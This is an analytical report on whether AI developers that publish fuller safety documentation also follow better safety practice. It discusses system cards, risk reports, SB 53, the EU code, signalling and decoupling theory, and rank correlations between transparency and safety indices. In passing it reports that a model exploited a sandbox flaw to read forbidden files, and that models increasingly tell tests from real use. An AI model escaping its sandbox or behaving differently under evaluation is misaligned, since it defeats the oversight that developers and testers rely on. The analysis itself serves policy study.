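# Do AI developers that publish better safety documentation also have better safety practices?

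## Safety documents, safety practice and how outsiders can observe each

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish documents about the dangers their models pose and the steps they take against them. Most of the work behind these documents happens in private, so outsiders often judge a developer's care by what it has published. Evidence is needed to tell whether developers with fuller documents also test more carefully, build stronger safeguards and govern themselves more firmly, or just write more.

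Safety documentation here means what a developer publishes about the risks of its models and how it handles them. Safety practice means what the developer does to test, safeguard and govern its models, whether or not it publishes any of it. Anyone can download the documentation, but few outsiders see the practice, and most attempts to measure practice rely on the documents.

### What developers publish

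A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies a new model and gives the results of pre-release tests, basic facts about the training and the model's known limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes this as common practice. A typical example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers, among many other topics, help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks and responses to harmful requests. It includes some unflattering results. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests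 somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) to read files it should not have reached.

A risk report covers all of a developer's models and judges how much danger remains overall after safeguards. Anthropic published the first one under its current policy in February 2026 and the second on August 14. The second is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

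A safety framework is a standing corporate policy that, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines it, outlines how a company manages risk and justifies why those practices keep the risk acceptable. Twelve companies had published one by then. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two such levels. A model rated "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must put safeguards and security controls in place. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes, and OpenAI must halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

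Developers also revise their frameworks, so anyone checking a developer's conduct against its framework has to know which version applied at the time. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, and by July it had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

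### When publication is a legal duty

Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023. Two sets of rules have since made some of this material mandatory, which affects how much anyone can infer from a document's existence.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. At or before each major release, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, which it can do in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive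 passages, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what their safety documents commit them to. It requires them to describe their approach to listed topics, such as capability thresholds and the use of third parties, but sets no minimum standard. A developer can therefore lower its risk of a breach by promising less. An analysis by the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to ensure safety.

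The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most advanced models, which can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only its safety chapter. Meta had not signed as of July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

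Signatories commit to adopting and implementing a framework. They must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report for each model, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires the report to include a justification of why the risks are acceptable, all relevant test results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate the risks. The fullest document about a model may therefore be one that no outside researcher can read, and a company that publishes little may still have detailed confidential documents.

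Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists powers to demand information, gain access to models, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, though the Commission says it prefers to start with dialogue with the companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the office's choices in its first months of enforcement would determine whether developers seriously comply with the code or treat it as a gesture.

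Among the companies these rules cover, having a framework no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. Anything a developer publishes beyond the minimum is still voluntary, so it might indicate the developer's attitude to safety.

### Completeness, accuracy and timeliness

A "good" safety document can mean one that is complete, accurate or published in time to be useful. A transparency score, which rates how much a developer discloses, mainly measures completeness.

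Completeness is the easiest of these to check, because a reader can compare the document with a list of topics. It's also the easiest to supply, because a document can describe practices that no company follows. For example, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is written for a hypothetical company. It is built mainly on the EU code and has sections on monitoring, outside assessors and a healthy risk culture.

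Accuracy is harder to judge from the document alone. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons worsened in retrospect. A long and candid document can be wrong without anyone lying, because its author may believe in a safeguard that isn't fully working.

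Whether a document is timely depends on what the reader wants to do with it. A system card that appears weeks after a release cannot help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day. Even a report published on time can become outdated. The August report describes conditions as of July 15, and thezvi (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

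### What counts as practice

Safety practice also has several parts, and a developer can be strong in one and weak in another. Testing examines what a model can do and how it behaves. For Mythos 5.1, it included sessions in which biology and chemistry specialists tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and then scored how useful it had been. Safeguards are meant to prevent dangerous capabilities from causing harm, and they include classifiers, access limits and security against model theft. Governance covers who makes decisions, what information they use and who can object.

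Nearly all of the Fable and Mythos card consists of test results, so testing is probably the part of safety practice that outsiders know best. They have less evidence about governance. The EU code suggests, for example, that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development, which an organisation chart can confirm. It also lists anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns as a sign of a healthy culture, but only the staff can say whether they feel that way.

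### Watching practice from outside

Outsiders have a few ways to learn about practice without taking the developer's word for it, and each one leaves something out.

Anyone with an account can test a released model, for instance by trying to persuade it to give forbidden help. Such tests provide direct evidence about safeguards, and the developer does not control the results. They provide very little evidence about governance and none about models the company uses only internally. A tester who uses Fable 5.1 also sees the model only with its extra safeguards on and cannot easily tell how it would behave without them. Bengio and colleagues report a further obstacle to testing, which is that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

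Incidents show how safety practices work in use, but incident counts are a poor way to compare companies. A popular model will produce more incidents than an obscure one, and a company that monitors closely will find more of them (detection bias). The worst outcomes are also too rare for counts to be informative. Official reporting won't help outsiders much with these comparisons. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days of discovery, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the annual summaries due from 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated.

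Employees can see things that outsiders can't, including unreleased models and arguments about whether to release them. However, the few who speak publicly are self-selected, and each knows only part of the company. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a danger or a violation to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but those reports don't go to the public.

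Finally, a developer can show outsiders unpublished material. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the passages it had redacted and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In 2026 METR used non-public material to examine the section of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reader of the public text could have suspected this but could not have checked it against the unpublished evidence. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed during the review.

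Access of this kind probably gives outsiders the best view of practice, but it depends on an invitation. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes. The trust did not request a review of the August report, as thezvi noted. Companies that invite reviewers may well differ from those that never do, so even excellent reviews would be a skewed sample of the industry.

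### Why two ratings can agree for the wrong reason

Given these obstacles, one could rate practice from documents, but the ratings may not match what companies actually do. Several organisations score developers on transparency or on safety, and one could check whether companies that do well on one score also do well on the other. Suppose one rater counts how many of ten questions about safety each of four companies answers in public. Another rater reads the same documents and counts how many of ten important precautions each company seems to take. An inspector with full access then visits all four and counts the precautions actually in place.

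| Company | Questions answered | Precautions visible in documents | Precautions the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (1st) | 8 (1st) | 8 (2nd) |
| B | 7 (2nd) | 5 (3rd) | 6 (4th) |
| C | 5 (3rd) | 6 (2nd) | 9 (1st) |
| D | 2 (4th) | 1 (4th) | 7 (3rd) |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relationship, to -1 for the reverse order. The usual version, Spearman's, uses *S*, the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. For *n* companies, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), which is 1 − *S*/10 for four companies.

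The two ratings drawn from documents differ only in that B and C swap places, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Between the questions answered and the inspector's count, the rank differences are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so *S* is 10 and the correlation is zero. The first correlation could be mistaken for strong evidence that open companies are safe, but both of its ratings come from documents.

None of the four companies lied. Company D takes seven precautions but gets credit for one, because it hardly writes anything down, and this puts it at the bottom of both ratings. This is common-method bias, in which a correlation comes out too high because both measures share a source. The rating of practice from documents still has some value in this example, since its correlation with the inspector's count is 0.6. But it can't be used to show that documentation and practice go together, because the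 rating itself depends on documentation.

The small sample is a separate problem. Four companies can be ranked in 24 different orders, and four of those orders would have a correlation of at least 0.8 with any fixed ranking, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high one time in six. Comparing the dozen developers with published frameworks would make the result less sensitive to chance, but a dozen is still a small sample.

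There are few real counterparts to the inspector. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks "so far remain limited", because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. They also cited a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled some measures in their earlier voluntary commitments more fully than others, and they expected compliance with the frameworks to vary similarly between companies. METR's later review of the February risk report goes deeper than an outsider could with public documents, but it covers one section of one company's report, and its main finding concerns the strength of an argument rather than whether Anthropic had kept to its policy.

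## Why documentation and practice might go together, and why they might not

Outsiders can rarely inspect safety practices directly, and what they can infer from a long system card depends on why it is long. The developer may have had many test results to report, or just many people available to write. Documentation and practice might go together for several plausible reasons and might not for several others, and more than one of these could apply to the same company.

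### Reporting as a result of careful work, or a cause of it

The simplest reason to expect a link is that careful work produces material to report. A developer that has asked biologists to test its model can publish the results. One that hasn't must leave the section out, write something vague or invent results. If this is the whole explanation, the developers that did the most work should publish the fullest documents, with details that are hard to make up, such as failed tests and changes of method. In that case, neither publishing nor a law requiring it would itself make anyone safer.

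Documentation could also improve practice, if having to write a report forces a developer to do the work. A team that must describe its outside evaluators by release day has to find some or admit that it had none. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that better records of risk management would increase safety and reduce costs. They want the US government's voluntary AI risk framework to call for records of how developers trade off risks and why, because a developer can't easily write down its reasons without having some. If they are right, practice should improve after a company starts reporting, especially on the topics the report must cover.

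Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters. They consider documentation a necessary part of a working safety process, but not a sign that the process works. They think it helps only when teams use it to work through decisions, rather than filling it in afterwards as a formality. They also point out that the benefit of documentation is widely assumed but still needs testing. Drafts could show whether a risk assessment came before the decision to release a model and whether it changed that decision, which the published version usually can't.

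### Publishing as a signal

A document can also be informative because it is hard to produce. This idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In the standard version of the model, as *Signaling to Experts* summarises it, education doesn't make workers more productive but is harder for less productive workers to obtain, so employers can use it to tell workers apart. A candid safety report could work in the same way if it is harder for a careless developer to produce than for a careful one. The careless developer would have to run tests it had skipped, reveal bad results or risk punishment for lying.

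Suppose a report takes a careful developer 1 unit of effort and a careless one 5, and publishing it brings customers, recruits and goodwill worth 3 units. Only the careful developer gains by publishing. A larger reward, or a template that makes the report easier to imitate, can make publishing worthwhile for the careless developer too.

| Case | Reward | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain | Who publishes |
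|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 | Careful only |
| Larger reward | 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Both |
| Template cuts the careless developer's cost to 2 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | Both |

A safety report distinguishes developers with good practices from those with poor ones only if the reward makes publishing worthwhile for the first group but not the second. Its value as a signal therefore depends on what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls fakeability, which is how easily a developer can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

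The table assumes that every publisger gets the same reward, as would happen if customers only checked that a document existed. Warier readers would trust documents less once careless developers began publishing. Suppose there are twenty developers, half of them careful, and the value of publishing is the full reward multiplied by the share of publishers who are careful. With a full reward of 6, two careless developers will publish. Ten of the twelve publishers are then careful, so publishing is worth 5, which equals its cost to a careless developer, and no more of them have a reason to join. In the template case, where the full reward is 3 and the cost to a careless developer is 2, five careless developers will publish, because ten of the fifteen publishers are then careful and publishing is worth 2. In both cases, wary readers still learn something from documents, but less than if only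 careful developers published.

Good safety documentation is probably getting easier to imitate. A careless developer could adapt METR's example framework for a hypothetical company, and AI can now do much of the writing. Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models what happens when job applicants can buy AI help with their applications. The help saves weaker applicants more effort, and in some cases strong and weak applicants submit the same thing. In other cases employers can still tell them apart, but only because the strong applicants produce much more than they used to. By analogy, system cards could keep getting longer without readers learning any more from them. Vaccari's applicants can also offer evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is probably to let an outsider inspect its work.

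Penalties for false statements make it more expensive for a careless developer to publish documentation that misrepresents its practices, which helps keep documentation informative. But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties. Most of the deterrent would have to come from lost reputation or other lawsuits.

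### Promises that outsiders can enforce

A published promise may affect conduct because staff, journalists, customers and regulators can compare it with what the company does. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards have some legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not just by what is common. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A court might similarly hold a developer to a published safety standard that most of the industry ignores. If promises work this way, companies are likely to keep specific promises better than vague ones, and to keep them best where outsiders can see a breach.

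This only works if outsiders know what the company promised. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks with the companies' accounts of what changed. In its first framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". The second contains only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions the difference.

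### Decoupling and Goodhart's law

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) makes the classic argument against expecting a link. It argues that organisations often adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. When they get in the way of the work, an organisation can keep them without following them in practice, which is called decoupling. It then has good reason to avoid close inspection, which "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". Meyer and Rowan thought this most likely where outsiders find it hard to judge an organisation's output, as with schools and hospitals. Protection against rare catastrophes is surely even harder to judge.

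Documentation and practice can be decoupled even when staff are sincere and practice is good. Meyer and Rowan describe committed staff who make things work informally while the official structure stays the same. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures but differ widely in what they do. Among AI developers, the correlation between documentation and practice would then be weak rather than negative.

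Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. Documents may reflect practice fairly well until someone starts scoring them. If a rater gives a point for naming an executive responsible for safety, a company can quickly earn it without giving that executive any power to stop a release. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can game documentation requirements or comply only symbolically, and that a lot of irrelevant and incorrect documentation can be worse than none. If this is happening, scores should rise fastest on items that are easy to write about, while practices that nobody scores stay the same. A company whose score rises after its first rating may therefore have become more careful, or may only have learned what raters look for.

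### Structural secrecy

Documents can also mislead when everyone who contributes to them is sincere. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite a history of damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, lists more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents among her sources. Engineers and managers had repeatedly analysed the damage after flights and judged the risk acceptable, and NASA kept signed waivers showing that they had followed the rules for going ahead.

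NASA's pre-launch review had four levels. Vaughan found in *System Effects* that engineers at the lowest level brought thick packages of charts and argued for a day, while the top level saw two pages in ten minutes, without the contradictory data. She calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's structure, and its overseers' dependence on others for information, obscure how serious a problem is. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests to challenge what the project engineers told them.

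A system card is also a summary, often several steps removed from the raw results. If structural secrecy is common among AI developers, we would expect their documents to be honest but overconfident, and more overconfident at larger companies. The people who ran the tests might be surprised by what the published version leaves out.

Zhu tried to tell structural secrecy apart from decoupling. If companies' accounts of their revisions are incomplete because the writers can't see every change, they should miss changes that weakened commitments about as often as changes that strengthened them. If companies are protecting their image, the accounts should leave out the weakening changes more often. The accounts failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one, and the rate was higher for weakening changes in seven of eight revisions.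 Zhu concluded that the pattern fits decoupling but did not infer intent.

That is useful but not conclusive evidence. Language models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The test also assumes that structural secrecy is as likely to remove good news as bad, but even honest summarising may remove more of the bad. The assumption fits poorly with Vaughan's account, in which contradictory data dropped out as risk assessments moved up the hierarchy.

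### Careful companies that publish little

A company may also publish little because it wants to keep information from attackers or competitors. For example, a detailed description of a classifier's weak points would help people get past it. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends costly signals as a way to reveal intentions about AI but acknowledges tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

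*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how commercial competition affects a developer's decision to issue a safety warning. A developer with proof that its model has a dangerous capability can warn the public, which helps defenders prepare. But the warning also suggests that the developer is ahead, so a rival may speed up. Suppose a warning is worth 2 to the developer and has a 50% chance of making the rival speed up. If the rival does, an advanced developer loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1, so their expected losses are 1 and 0.5. The advanced developer will therefore issue a warning only if preparing it costs less than 1, while the less advanced one will issue it if the cost is below 1.5.

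In Ding's model, the developers with the most progress to protect withhold warnings more often. The model covers warnings about a specific hazard, not whole system cards, and it shows only that an incentive to withhold them could exist. A regulator or auditor with confidential access should find a lot of good unpublished work if secrecy explains a developer's thin documents, and little if carelessness does.

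### Common causes

Documentation and practice could also improve together without either affecting the other. A rich company can afford both testers and technical writers. Model capability can also affect both. Ding assumes that dangerous findings are more common in more advanced projects, which seems reasonable. A developer with a weak model would then have less to test, guard against and write about. Regulation can affect both too, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to follow it.

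If common causes fully explain the link between documentation and practice, the link should disappear among companies with similar revenue, models and legal duties. But there are so few leading developers that close matches are hard to find. Adjusting for size could also hide a real effect if, for example, careful practice wins customers and so helps some companies grow.

### Why the most careful developer can look worst

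Detection bias affects any comparison that relies on the flaws developers report. Imagine two developers whose models each have 20 serious flaws. One searches hard, finds 16, publishes them all and fixes 12. The other barely looks, finds 4, publishes them and fixes them all. The first model has 8 flaws left and the second has 16, but the first looks worse in the developers' reports because it has four times as many published flaws and 4 known flaws still unfixed, while the second has none.

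A researcher who judges safety practices by counting reported flaws would rate a developer with fuller documentation as worse, even if its practices are better. But a long list of flaws could come from either careful testing or a bad model. To tell which is the case, someone has to search the models being compared equally hard.

Criticising the developer that reports the most faults also gives all developers a reason to search for faults less. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank changed core assumptions in its risk model after an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

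### Whether documentation supports safety or substitutes for it

Supporters' best argument for fuller documentation is that specific public claims give other people something to check, even if companies aren't honest. An auditor, for example, needs a written policy to tell whether a company broke it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls its approach "trust but verify" and combines publication with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Kierans and colleagues add that good records reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure, which would give careful companies a reason to publish that careless ones lack. Supporters can accept that some companies will comply only symbolically and still argue that this calls for more checking, not fewer documents.

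Critics use the term "safety-washing" for safety work, or the appearance of it, that earns a company more trust than it deserves. The strongest form of this argument is that companies can mislead people without lying. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* notes that they offer plenty of true information that is still misleading. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that developers can test the trustworthiness of general-purpose AI only imperfectly and cannot guarantee it. In their view, practices built on tools such as red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) have nonetheless made safety claims acceptable, which helps commercial development to continue. Meyer and Rowan observed that boards, accrediting agencies and governments often accept an organisation's formal structure at face value. Better documents could therefore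 lead outsiders to inspect less, and practice could then get worse as documentation improves.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone checks the claims in the documents. The safety-washing argument is strong when no outsider can test those claims, and much weaker when a document comes with raw results and a report from a reviewer who had full access. Evidence about developers alone can't settle the argument's other claim, that documents make outsiders complacent, because that depends on how readers respond.

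### Observations that would separate the explanations

A correlation between documentation and practice would fit several of these explanations equally well, so more specific comparisons are needed. One is to follow companies before and after a reporting duty takes effect, alongside companies the duty doesn't cover. If practice improves only at the covered companies, writing reports or facing outside enforcement probably helps. If only their documents improve, decoupling or Goodhart's law is more likely. Looking at topics the duty leaves out would help distinguish real improvement from reports tailored to the requirements.

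When a document doesn't match what was done, asking the staff who did the work would help distinguish decoupling from structural secrecy. Under decoupling, many of them should already know that the official procedure isn't followed. Under structural secrecy, they may believe the document is accurate, or assume management has seen the details it leaves out.

Testing other explanations requires access that few outsiders have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. If assessors spent the same effort at each company, they could largely remove detection bias and find out whether companies that publish very little are secretive or careless. But they would have to include those companies, not just the ones that invite reviewers.

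## Comparisons of transparency scores with other safety ratings

No outsider has yet inspected all the leading developers with equal access and effort, but comparing published ratings from different groups is one way to look for a link between documentation and practice. Researchers from Stanford and other universities rate how much companies disclose. Three other ratings cover how well companies manage risk, what their safety frameworks commit them to, and whether they have kept their promises to the White House. All four ratings are based mostly on what companies publish, so their scores could agree because they share a source of evidence, a problem known as common-method bias.

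### What the four schemes measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Thirty-four questions concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Thirty concern the model itself, including its architecture, abilities, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles misuse. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 89% of the time.

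The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, followed by two smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, both Chinese companies. France's Mistral got 18, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each.

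A company can earn points by disclosing something unimpressive. For example, a developer that trains its model on someone else's hardware may not know how much energy the training used, but it can still get the point by saying so and naming the company that has the figure. A developer also gets credit for measuring and publishing the effect of its safeguards, whether that effect is weak or strong.

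The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to grade conduct as well as disclosure. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies with 37 indicators in six domains, including Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

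Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, which is a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is a C in the summary table but a C+ in one passage of the text. Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. The other three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scores only the text of twelve companies' frameworks, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company says it will identify, analyse and reduce risks, and who will make the decisions. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion would get 54%.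 SaferAI's earlier ratings used all public documents, but this one excludes system cards and research papers, partly because including them might have favoured companies that publish a lot.

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to attack their own models to find flaws and to protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the companies using only evidence they had released themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI first at 83% and Apple last at 13%.

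Some of the points in that study were easy to get. Watermarking and related measures had the highest average, 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models met those indicators automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other actions worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

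The raters have interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and its president, Max Tegmark, complained when one edition of its index was released that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants", The American Bazaar reported. Companies get credit on one indicator in the index for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Outside experts give the grades, but the institute chooses the experts and indicators and gathers the evidence. The Stanford centre behind the transparency index has partnerships with Google and IBM, which Wan and colleagues say did not affect the results. SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third in SaferAI's ranking.

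### Companies that appear in more than one scheme

Thirteen companies have scores in at least two of the schemes, if Google DeepMind counts as Google and Alibaba Cloud as Alibaba. The table also includes the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which came out the same month as the transparency index and covered eight companies.

| Company | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Safety Index, Winter 2025 (out of 4.3) | Safety Index, Summer 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI framework score | White House commitments score |
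|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google | 41 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 31 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 14 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 16% | – |
| Amazon | 39 | – | – | 18% | 67% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 1.02 | 0.47 | – | – |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.98 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Mistral | 18 | – | 0.33 | – | – |
| IBM | 95 | – | – | – | 53% |
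| Microsoft | – | – | – | 18% | 73% |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | – | – | – | 8% | 43% |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all four schemes. The Safety Index concentrates on developers of the most capable models. Neither edition includes the three companies with the highest transparency scores, so comparisons of the two indexes leave them out.

### Agreement between the transparency index and the Safety Index

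The correlations in this section are this report's own calculations from the published scores. Seven companies appear in both the transparency index and the winter Safety Index. Their ranks among those seven are as follows.

| Company | Transparency rank | Safety Index rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 6 | 4 |
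| Meta | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| xAI | 7 | 4 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 16) / (7 × 48), or 0.71. The correlation is similar, at 0.79, in the summer edition, which adds Mistral as an eighth company.

Seven or eight companies are too few to show much. If the two winter rankings were unrelated, chance would still produce a correlation of at least 0.71 about 4% of the time. A standard approximation, which is rough for so few companies, gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.96. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no relationship to a nearly perfect one. The summer interval is a little narrower, at about 0.2 to 0.96, but it isn't an independent check because seven of the eight companies are the same.

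Both winter rankings put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI above the other four companies, and this split accounts for most of the agreement between them. Two rankings that shared this split but ordered the companies at random within each group would have an average correlation of 0.75, slightly more than the actual figure. Among the four lower companies alone, the correlation is −0.4. In the summer edition, which includes Mistral as a fifth lower company, it is 0.2. Even if we take the Safety Index at face value, we can therefore infer almost nothing from transparency scores about which of the lower companies is more careful.

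The split could easily have a common cause, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all build some of the most capable models. Meta is one of the world's largest companies but scored well below Anthropic on both ratings, so money alone doesn't explain the split.

The split also depends on small differences in score. DeepSeek is only three points behind OpenAI on transparency, and four more points would have put it ahead and cut the winter correlation to 0.57. The two measures differ most on xAI, which came last of the seven on transparency but fourth in the winter Safety Index. Its winter score was only 0.19 above the lowest score, Alibaba's. xAI answered the institute's survey for the winter edition but not for the summer edition, in which it came seventh of nine, though reviewers also had many other complaints about it.

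### Who wrote the transparency submissions

The transparency index doesn't measure disclosure the same way for every company. Seven companies wrote their own submissions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The index team wrote the other six, for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, using public material that its members and an AI agent found. The companies that wrote their own submissions averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25.

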